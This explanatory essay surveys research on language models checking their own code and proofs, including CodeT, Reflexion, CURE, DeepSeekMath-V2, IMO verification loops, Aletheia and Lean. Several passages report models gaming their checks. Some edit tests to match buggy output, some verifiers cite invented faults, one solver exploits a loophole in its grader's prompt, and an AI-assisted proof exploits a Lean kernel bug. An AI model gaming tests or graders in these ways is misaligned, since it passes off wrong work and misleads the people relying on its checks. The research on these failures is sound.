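In the CodeT paper's example, the task is to return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, so their score is 2 × 3 = 6. A third program passes four tests and scores 1 × 4 = 4, so CodeT submits one of the first two. In the main experiments, the researchers replaced the number of programs with its square root to give the tests more weight. The scores in the example would then be 4.2 and 4.

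Like self-consistency, CodeT relies on wrong answers being more varied than right ones. In one task, a function had to check whether every number in a list was below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 of the tests the model had written, while a group of 30 programs that mishandled numbers equal to the threshold passed 226. Counting only the tests passed would have selected a wrong program, but CodeT chose a correct one because it also counts how many programs agree.

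The table gives results for the strongest Codex model on HumanEval and MBPP, a set of short Python problems written by crowd workers. The "largest group" method runs the programs on the test inputs, ignores the expected outputs, and submits a program from the largest group of programs that produced the same outputs.

| Benchmark | One program | Largest group | CodeT | At least one of 100 correct |
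|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 47.0% | 55.1% | 65.8% | 92.1% |
| MBPP | 58.1% | 62.0% | 67.7% | 84.5% |

Running the programs and looking for agreement gave about two fifths of CodeT's gain on each benchmark. Most of the rest probably came from the expected results in the model's tests, which were useful even though some were wrong. CodeT achieved 42% of the possible gain from selection on HumanEval and 36% on MBPP.

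Self-written tests were much less useful on hard problems. When each problem in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, included one correct example of an input and its output, a single program succeeded 1.0% of the time, and CodeT raised the success rate to 3.2%. Discarding every program that failed that example instead raised the rate to 9.9%, far more than CodeT did with the model's own tests. Applying CodeT to the remaining programs gave 9.6%.

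CodeT also benefited from hiding the programs from the model while it wrote the tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models saw faulty code before writing tests, only 2.98% of the tests failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. The models also wrote substantially more tests that counted the faulty behaviour as correct than they did after seeing the corrected code.

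### When the test is the mistake

For programming, Reflexion relied on self-written tests instead of the answer key it used for HotpotQA. The system kept up to six of GPT-4's tests that were valid code, and submitted the first program that passed them all. Shinn and colleagues report these results for Python and for Rust, another programming language:

| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | Reflexion | Programs that passed the tests but were wrong | Programs that failed the tests but were right |
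|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |

(The last two columns are shares of the programs that passed and of those that failed.)

If these figures describe GPT-4's first attempts, the tests it wrote for HumanEval in Python passed about 84% of correct programs and 5% of incorrect ones. Its MBPP tests passed nearly 90% of correct programs but also about 70% of incorrect ones, so passing them was weak evidence that a program was correct.

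Shinn and colleagues attribute Reflexion's lower score on MBPP in Python to wrong programs that passed the model's own tests. But submitting a program that was already wrong can't lower the score, and Reflexion raised the score on MBPP in Rust with almost the same share of such programs. Unless the drop is due to chance, some correct programs must have become wrong. This can happen when a correct program fails a wrong test and the model then changes the program. On MBPP in Python, 59% of the programs that failed their tests were correct.

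The tests still seem to have helped. On 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems in Rust, GPT-4 scored 60% alone and 68% with Reflexion. Without the tests, it had no signal to stop revising and scored 52%. With the tests but without Reflexion's written notes on each failure, it scored 60%. The 68% and 52% scores each differ from the 60% baseline by only four problems.

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) also finds, on both HumanEval and MBPP, that when a program failed a self-written test, the test was wrong more often than the program. A system therefore has to decide which of the two to change. *TDD-Agent* (2026) lets the model revise both after a failure. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses agreement between programs and tests, as CodeT does, but to discard bad tests instead of to choose programs.

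Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-Based Test Generation* that replacing a test's expected result with the program's actual output can erase the evidence of a bug. For example, a model's leap-year program might wrongly return True for 1900, and the model might change a correct test to match. The test would then pass only because it expects whatever the program already returns.

### Repair compared with fresh attempts

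A correct test can show that a program is wrong without showing how to repair it. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) studied repair using tests that came with each task, so the expected results didn't depend on the model. When a program failed, the model read the error message, explained the failure and wrote a new version. The researchers compared this with writing the same total number of programs from scratch and running the same tests on them.

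Researchers compared repairing programs with generating new ones by testing GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS, a collection taken from coding websites. Ten initial programs with one repair each succeeded 1.05 times as often as 20 new programs. Two initial programs with ten repairs each succeeded 0.97 times as often as 22 new ones. Variety among the initial programs mattered more than repeated repair, probably because it made at least one of them more likely to be nearly right. The largest gain for GPT-4 in any setting was 8%. These comparisons don't count the computation used to write the explanations that guided the repairs, although the overall trends were the same when the researchers counted tokens instead of programs.

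GPT-4's explanations of its errors appear to have limited its ability to repair its code. The researchers asked 16 human programmers to explain the faults in 40 of its failed programs. When GPT-4 worked from its own explanations, 33.3% of its repairs passed the tests, compared with 52.6% when it worked from the programmers'. On competition-level problems, the figures were 3.7% and 14.7%. Among 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and seven of the programmers' were obviously inaccurate. The programmers expressed uncertainty in seven of theirs, while GPT-4 never did.

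### Do agents that write tests solve more problems?

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks. Each task gives an agent a report of a real problem in a Python project and a copy of the project's code. After the agent finishes, the benchmark tests whether the problem is fixed and whether existing features still work.

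The agents used mini-SWE-agent, a simple system in which a model works by typing commands. Its standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but lets the model decide how. In the first 3,000 runs, six leading models of December 2025 each attempted every task once.

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks with new test files | Share with test files among solved tasks | Share with test files among unsolved tasks |
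|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 63.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 82.5% |

GPT-5.2 hardly ever wrote test files, but it solved more tasks than Kimi K2 Thinking, which almost always wrote them. This is weak evidence about the value of tests, because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing one model's solved and unsolved tasks is also inconclusive, because an agent may test more when a task is hard. When agents wrote test files, they ran them an average of 6.5 times for unsolved tasks and 4.8 times for solved ones.

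The other 2,000 runs give better evidence. The researchers told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any. They then compared each model's new runs with its earlier runs on the same 500 tasks.

| Model and new instruction | Tasks where it started or stopped writing tests as told | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the change, in points | Input tokens |
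|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, no new tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, no new tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of tasks solved is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same, although it solved 27 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so some of these changes are probably random.

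The results don't show that self-written tests are useless. Both models that had to stop writing them solved fewer tasks, and the intervals allow for a loss of about six points. The prompt also may not be the only cause of a change, because the earlier and later runs sometimes used different versions of mini-SWE-agent or reached the model through a different service.

An agent that writes no test files can still check its work. It can run the project's existing tests, whose expected results come from people, or try a few lines of code on the command line. The researchers counted only new files with names that marked them as tests, so GPT-5.2's 2.4% does not show how often it checked its work. The experiment measures how much adding self-written tests helps an agent that already has these other ways to check.

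The test files often contained no expected result to check the output against. The five models that wrote enough test files to analyse produced 44,196 statements that printed a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, which compare a value with an expected one or check some other condition. A printed value shows the agent what its code does, but the agent still has to judge whether that is right. More than half of each model's assertions required one exact value, so if the model was wrong about that value, the assertion would reject correct code.

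Agents can also confidently submit wrong work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, separates whether a check ran properly from whether it can distinguish good work from bad. In one set of 1,750 runs by four models, one model submitted work in all of its runs but solved the task in only 44% of them, according to an outside check.

### Training the coder and the tester together

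Poor tests may limit what a model can learn about its own code, but training might improve those tests. Wang and colleagues propose CURE, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train one model to write both programs and tests. For each training task, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. The system runs every program on the model's tests and on a set of true tests supplied with the task. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the true tests.

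The reward for a program is the number of true tests it passes. The reward for a test depends on how it treats right and wrong programs:

- If every right program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any right program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

If six of the 16 programs are correct and ten are incorrect, a test earns 7 when all six correct programs pass it and seven incorrect ones fail. It earns −3 when a correct program fails it and three incorrect ones pass. A test that every program passes earns 0, so the model can't succeed by writing tests that are too easy.

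Wang and colleagues derived this reward from a condition for choosing the program that passes the most tests. Let p be the chance that a self-written test is right, u the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and v the chance that it passes a wrong test. Assume that a right program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. It then passes a share p of all tests, while a wrong program passes a share p·u + (1 − p)·v. With enough independent tests, the right program comes out ahead if

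p(1 − u) > (1 − p)v.

In one experiment with this reward, u was 36.5% and v was 9.1%. At those rates, the right program would win even if only slightly more than one test in eight were right, because wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests. A simpler reward, which only required right programs to pass, gave a u of 42.2% and a v of 14.7%.

Wang and colleagues note that the method can fail when a function has only two possible outputs. The leap-year function, for example, returns only true or false, so any program that is wrong about 1900 will pass any test that is wrong about 1900. On that input, v is 100% and u is zero, and the right program wins only if most of the tests for 1900 are right. If most are wrong, adding more tests makes the wrong choice more certain.

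CURE improved test writing much more than programming. The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters and measured them on five benchmarks. On average, the share of tests that were correct rose by 37.8 percentage points, while accuracy when the model wrote a single program rose by 5.3 points. Accuracy when the model chose among 16 programs using 16 of its own tests rose by 9.0 points. On contest problems from the website Codeforces, the larger model's share of correct tests rose from 20.7% to 82.3%, and its accuracy when choosing among programs rose from 12.5% to 25.9%.

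Better tests also helped GPT-4o-mini, which CURE had not trained. It solved 12.0% of the Codeforces problems with one program per problem and 13.5% when it chose among 16 using its own tests. With tests from a 4-billion-parameter model that CURE had trained, it solved 21.2%.

Wang and colleagues say CURE works without "ground-truth code", meaning a correct program for each task. It still needs the true tests to judge every program, and it uses those programs to judge every self-written test. Liang and colleagues make this point in their survey and find similar dependencies in other methods. PyTester writes tests from a description alone, but during training it runs them on a reference program. UTRL, as *RM -RF* (2026) describes it, trains one model to write tests that catch bugs in a second model's code, while the second model learns to pass them. It also uses reference programs in training.

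Once a model has been trained to write tests, its tests can be used to check code for tasks that have no true tests. Wang and colleagues used tests from their 4-billion-parameter model as the only reward for training Qwen2.5-14B, and the gains were comparable to those from training on true tests. Qwen2.5-14B was trained without true tests, but the smaller model had learned to write good tests by training with them.

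## Models trained to grade their own proofs

A mathematical proof can't be tested by running it, as a program can. Many proof problems have no final answer to check, and when there is one, a model can reach it through bad reasoning. A grader has to read the whole argument and decide whether each step follows. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model to grade proofs this way, starting with proofs that mathematicians had graded and ending with its own.

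### How well models grade proof steps

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well existing models grade proofs. It used 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 problems from ten recent competitions. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in these solutions, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a proper justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this standard, 58% of the steps were right. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions had no wrong step.

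The researchers then had 29 models grade the same steps and measured their balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of correct steps a model accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects, so a model that accepts everything scores 50%. GPT-5 scored highest, at 86.5%. The table shows the results for four other models. Its last two columns are calculated from balanced accuracy and a second average that Pandit and colleagues report.

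| Grader | Balanced accuracy | Right steps accepted (TPR) | Wrong steps accepted (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 88% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 97% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 98% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 98% | 90% |

The weak graders rarely objected to anything. The odds that a step is right roughly quadruple when Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts it, but rise only about 10% when GPT-4.1 does. The models rank roughly the same as graders as they do at solving hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a model may need some minimum ability to solve problems before it can check solutions. Graders often missed gaps in justification. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a claim about every input but proved it for only one, and an open model from ByteDance accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

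When grading, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's. It also missed more errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. But GPT-5 also missed more errors in Gemini's solutions than in any others, so Gemini's mistakes were hard for both models to detect, and Gemini's leniency towards its own work can't fully explain why it missed them.

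On almost every problem, each of the three models judged more of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. A model that accepted every step would score the same on both, so a higher score for judging means that the model rejected more wrong steps than right ones. But the grading rule also counts every step that relies on a mistake as wrong, so noticing one mistake can help a model judge several steps correctly. Finding the first wrong step is harder. When asked for it directly, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 70.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5%. Grading every step first raised these figures to 76.7% and 66.1%.

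### Training a verifier on expert grades

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that models trained to produce correct final answers often claimed that a proof was valid when it had obvious flaws. The researchers collected 17,503 problems from the Art of Problem Solving website and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a random sample of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

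They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier, which reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a grade. If s is the expert's grade and s′ is the verifier's, the reward is

R_format · R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

R_format is 1 if the report follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives a worthless proof 0.5 earns half the reward, and one that gives it 1 earns none.

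This reward has a loophole, because it depends on the grade and not on the faults listed. A verifier can correctly give a bad proof 0 while citing a fault that isn't there, much as GPT-4 rejected graph colourings because of lines that didn't exist. A generator that tried to fix such faults would gain nothing from the report. Shao and colleagues therefore added a second check, which they call meta-verification. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's reports for accuracy, and the researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. The verifier's reward became

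R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade for the report. Because the terms multiply, a correct grade supported only by invented faults now earns little or nothing.

The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades for proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier that measured this improvement had also supplied the reward, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write reports that the meta-verifier scores highly.

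### Rewarding an honest self-grade

The researchers next trained a generator to write proofs, using the verifier's grade as its reward. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The generator could use the verifier's criticism but didn't judge its own proofs by the same standard.

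Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded the self-assessment as well. The generator writes a proof Y followed by an assessment Z, which lists faults and gives a grade s′. The verifier grades the proof, and its grade s is the proof reward R_Y. The full reward is

R = R_format · (0.76·R_Y + 0.24·R_Z), where R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta(Z).

The table shows the reward in six cases, assuming the response has the right format and the assessment gets the highest possible R_meta.

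| Verifier's grade for the proof | Generator's grade for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that writes a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it admits the proof is worthless and 0 if it claims the proof is correct. It receives a much larger reward if it repairs the proof and then grades it correctly, so its best strategy is to look for faults and fix them before it finishes its response.

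The formula limits what a self-grade can show about a proof in two ways. It rewards the generator for agreeing with the verifier, so it gives no incentive to report a fault that the verifier would miss. It also gives no incentive to reserve a grade of 1 for proofs that the generator rates as almost certain to earn it. Suppose the generator estimates that its proof has a 60% chance of earning 1 and a 40% chance of earning 0. The expected value of 1 − |s′ − s| is 0.6 for a self-grade of 1, 0.5 for a self-grade of 0.5, and 0.4 for a self-grade of 0, so the best self-grade is 1 despite the 40% chance that the proof earns 0.

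### Labelling harder proofs with more computation

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and the verifier began to miss them. The verifier needed new graded examples, but hard proofs take experts a long time to grade. Shao and colleagues replaced this work with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier reads the same proof many times and writes a separate report each time.
2. Whenever a report lists faults, the model checks the report several times. The report counts as valid if most of these checks confirm its findings.
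3. If enough valid reports agree on the lowest grade that any report gave, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no reading produces a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1.
5. In unclear cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

The procedure depends on many readings because one of them may catch a fault that the verifier usually misses. If each reading has an independent 10% chance of noticing a fault, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 readings will notice it. The procedure also depends on confirming reported faults, which is easier than finding them. But if the verifier can't recognise a fault at all, the procedure will label the proof correct.

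Pandit and colleagues had a small open model, gpt-oss-20B, grade each solution up to 16 times with little reasoning and took the majority verdict on every step. This was no better than a single reading, but letting the model reason for longer before giving one verdict helped a great deal. The result for repeated readings is compatible with DeepSeek's, because a majority vote discards a fault that only one reading in ten notices, while DeepSeek's procedure keeps it if the second check confirms it.

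Training used human grades at three points. Experts graded the first set of proofs, graded the verifier's reports to train the meta-verifier, and, in the earlier rounds, graded new proofs using the verifier's reports. In the last two rounds, the automatic procedure replaced expert grading entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. Neither the verifier nor the generator needed a reference solution, so the finished model can check a proof without outside help, although it learned what counts as a fault from mathematicians.

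The final model both wrote and graded proofs. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier first and initialized the generator from it. They then merged the two skills into a single model, which became the next round's verifier.

### Contest results and repeated self-checking

For the hardest problems, the final model starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 assessments of each. It keeps the 64 best proofs and selects eight assessments of each, favouring those that found faults. It then writes a new proof from each pair of a proof and one of its selected assessments. It repeats this up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 assessments. Mathematicians then graded the best proof for each problem.

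| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with part marks on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, and the best human entrant scored 90. Its proofs for the problems it solved passed all 64 checks, and for the problems it didn't solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. All three contests took place before DeepSeek released the model, so its training data may have included some of the problems.

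A smaller experiment tested repeated self-checking on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO. The model wrote a proof and graded it, then revised it until it gave itself full marks or reached a limit on the number of attempts. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt to eight. Among 32 runs on each problem, the proof that the model rated highest scored well above the average. But these scores came from DeepSeek's own verifier, which the generator was trained to satisfy, so the mathematicians' grades for the contests are better evidence.

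MiniMax, another Chinese company, built a similar system called MaxProof, in which one model writes, criticises and repairs proofs. According to Engineer's Codex's *Generate, Critique, Repair*, this loop raised the model's score from 27 to 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and from 26 to 36 on the 2026 US Olympiad. The verifier is deliberately strict and rejects some good proofs to avoid rewarding bad ones, which suits this system because the model can try again after a rejection.

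### Training to answer and training to judge

DeepSeek trained proof-writing and grading together, so its results don't separate the effects of the two. Chen and colleagues separated them in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with known answers, rewarding one version for answering correctly and the other only for judging its own answers correctly. The second version judged equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

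The table gives average accuracy on six sets of problems, followed by accuracy at judging answers written by a different model.

| Model | Solving, trained to answer | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to answer | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
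| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge solutions were about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. Their solutions were also shorter, and the 7B judge needed only about a quarter as many tokens as the 7B solver. Chen and colleagues think the judge caught its mistakes sooner and did fewer checks that changed nothing. When they planted errors partway through solutions to 1,545 problems, the 7B judge recovered more often than the 7B solver, which supports this explanation.

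The design of the experiment explains much of this asymmetry. Training the model to answer doesn't reward it for judging well, and its own answers become harder to judge as it improves. A model trained to judge has to decide whether an answer to a mathematics problem is right, and one way is to solve the problem and compare answers. Training to judge would then also give it practice in solving, with the verdict from each attempt checked against the answer key.

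Both cases depend on an answer key. Every label on the model's answers came from comparing them with known answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can improve by relying on its own judgments. Training the model to judge also took more computation per step, because it had to write answers before judging them.

The finding that training to answer doesn't improve judgement may not extend to larger models. Training to answer raised the 7B model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions by 4.4 points, nearly as much as training to judge did. The clearest evidence for the asymmetry comes from the 1.5B model. Adding its verdicts to a majority vote raised its score on 500 MATH problems from 55.2% to 56.4% after it was trained to judge, but lowered the score from 54.2% to 53.0% after it was trained to answer.

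Alternating between the two kinds of training, as DeepSeek did, gave the best average accuracy for the 1.5B and 7B models, 22.7% and 40.3% respectively. The 3B model did about equally well with alternation and with training only to judge.

### An Olympiad loop built from prompts

Four months before DeepSeek published its model, a loop with no special training had also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built it from prompts that work with any strong model:

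1. The model writes a solution and then reviews and improves it.
2. Under a second prompt, it acts as a strict grader. It goes through the solution step by step and lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the support is incomplete. The prompt forbids it to repair anything.
3. The model can review this list and delete mistaken complaints.
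4. It revises the solution and sends it back to the grader.
5. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the grader five times, and gives up if serious faults keep appearing.

The loop solved five problems with each of three models. When the same models wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the best one themselves, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. At a 2025 contest for university students, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% without it.

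Some of this gain came from additional reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per response, and it used nearly all of them on its first attempt at an IMO problem. Each review gave it a new allowance to continue the work. The loop also used far more computation than generating 32 samples, since solving one problem could take many runs of the loop.

Huang and Yang didn't measure the grader's accuracy, but they had the impression that it rarely missed a critical error and would probably catch any it missed if run a few more times. A later test by Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), contradicted this. On 28 of 30 harder problems in the style of the IMO, the loop produced a solution that its own grader gave full marks five times in a row. A grader with access to a reference solution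 judged most of these solutions completely wrong.

If each check independently passed a wrong proof 30% of the time, only about one wrong proof in 400 would pass five checks. The five verdicts were clearly not independent, since the same model gave them under the same prompt. Revision made things worse, because each round removes the faults that the grader detects and leaves the rest, so the loop can end with a wrong proof that this particular grader accepts. Dang and colleagues call this a "cognitive well", and found that the solver had exploited a loophole in the grader's prompt. The loop did well on the IMO because its models could solve five of the six problems. When the models can't solve a problem, any solution the grader accepts is wrong.

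One remedy is to test doubtful claims outside the proof. When a proof stalls, the model states the missing steps as separate conjectures. Copies of the model that have never seen the proof try to prove each conjecture, while others try to disprove it. If they disprove it, the solver learns that its approach was wrong, which the grader might never have flagged. One solver also starts from scratch each round.

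When both used Gemini 2.5 Pro, this better-designed loop more than doubled the older loop's score of 24% on the same 30 problems. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, it scored 67.1% at about $31 per problem. DeepSeekMath-V2, the trained model, scored 61.9% at up to an estimated $3,000 per problem. That is far better than the older loop, which it had tied on the IMO, but the base models and budgets differ. The better-designed loop, with a newer model, also scored slightly higher than DeepSeekMath-V2 without training the grader.

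### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Contest problems have known solutions, so a grader can always find out later whether a proof was right. Google DeepMind tried the same kind of loop on questions with no known answer. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, an agent built on an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, Google's model for hard reasoning problems. Aletheia writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, checks and revises it, and can use tools such as search.

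In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open in an online database. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia's verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians gave a definite grade to 200 of them and found the other 12 ambiguous.

| Human verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
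|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the answers that passed were therefore wrong. The team didn't grade the answers that the verifier rejected, so the verifier's exact error rates are unknown. It accepted about a fifth of all wrong answers if every rejected answer was wrong, and a larger share otherwise. A false positive rate of a fifth is similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the Olympiad steps, but it makes a pass much less reliable here because so few of the attempts were correct.

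The 50 answers to the wrong question show a different limit, which is that a verifier will find nothing wrong with a proof if it misreads the question the same way the solver did. Aletheia had not been told the database's conventions, and it often read a technical term in a valid but unintended sense, which could make a problem trivial. In one case, Aletheia correctly solved a problem exactly as Erdős had written it, and outside experts then realised that Erdős had stated it wrongly, an error that checking the proof's steps could not have revealed.

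Of the 13 remaining answers, five pointed to solutions already in the literature and four were rediscoveries of published results. The other four seemed new, though two solved only part of a problem. The team's experts thought none of the four was substantial enough for a research paper on its own. The experts spent longer searching the literature than checking the proofs.

Expert grades weren't perfectly reliable either. Four of five mathematicians accepted Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051. The fifth rejected it because one important step cited only "standard comparison theorems", and the five still disagreed after discussing it.

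### First Proof

Two months later, Aletheia did much better on First Proof, a set of ten questions that had come up in mathematicians' own research. The organisers released the questions on 5 February 2026 and kept their solutions private until the deadline eight days later. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten, according to a majority of the experts consulted. The experts unanimously accepted five of the proofs, and five of seven accepted the sixth, for problem 8.

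Aletheia gave no answer to the other four questions, either reporting that it had found no solution or running out of time. The team designed it this way because they believe many mathematicians would accept fewer answers in return for more reliable ones. On problem 7, Aletheia used over ten times as much computation as in any earlier case, partly because its verifier kept sending proofs back.

The score of six combines the results of two versions of Aletheia, which had different base models and answered the same six questions. One version got four right and the other got five. For each question, people with mathematical expertise chose which answer to submit as the preferred one. Choosing at random would have given 4.5 correct answers on average.

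Gemini 3 Deep Think also checked each answer before submission and could reject or revise it. The check removed a wrong answer to problem 3. It also judged one version's proof for problem 7 to be fixable and revised it, but experts found a critical flaw in the result. The proof assumed that a certain number had to be even, which is true only under a finiteness condition that the problem doesn't guarantee.

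Across the two versions, three of the 12 answers that passed every check were wrong or misread the question, compared with most of the answers that passed in the Erdős run. The team credits the lower error rate to better base models and a better agent design. The questions also differed. Each First Proof question had a proof its author already knew, while an open Erdős problem may be out of reach or badly stated. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model got about five of the ten First Proof questions right.

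Later in 2026, there were too many proofs for the available people to read. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them still unverified at release. OpenAI also supplied proofs of ten other results, on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, in a form that the software Lean could check.

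## What a proof checker leaves for models to check

When a model writes a proof in Lean, a program checks every step, so nobody has to rely on a model to grade the proof, as they might if it were written in ordinary language. But someone still has to check that the theorem in the Lean file is the intended one. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used Lean to check their refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture in computer science. Language models helped check that the theorems in the Lean files were the intended ones.

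### The hypothesis and its refutation

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a form of the SAT logic puzzles that Stav and colleagues gave to models. Each condition involves three variables, as in "x1 is true, or x4 is false, or x7 is true", and the task is to decide whether any setting of the variables satisfies every condition. With n variables, trying every setting takes 2^n attempts.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles. The constant can be small, so an algorithm that takes 2^(0.01n) steps would not refute the hypothesis. Refuting it would require getting below 2^(cn) steps for every c greater than zero.

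On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that does this. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains OpenAI's result in a blog post, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that hardly matters, the running time is

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)),

where O stands for some constant multiple. Since log log n grows more slowly than √log n, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n and eventually falls below cn for any c.

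Nobody can confirm this by running the algorithm, so all the evidence has to come from a proof. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with this running time tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### What Lean checks

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Lean's logic is richer, but the principle is the same. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the step or why.

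The kernel can have bugs. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account of one from July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The "disproof" exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers released a fix within about an hour of the report. Rechecking a proof with a separately written kernel gives some protection against such bugs.

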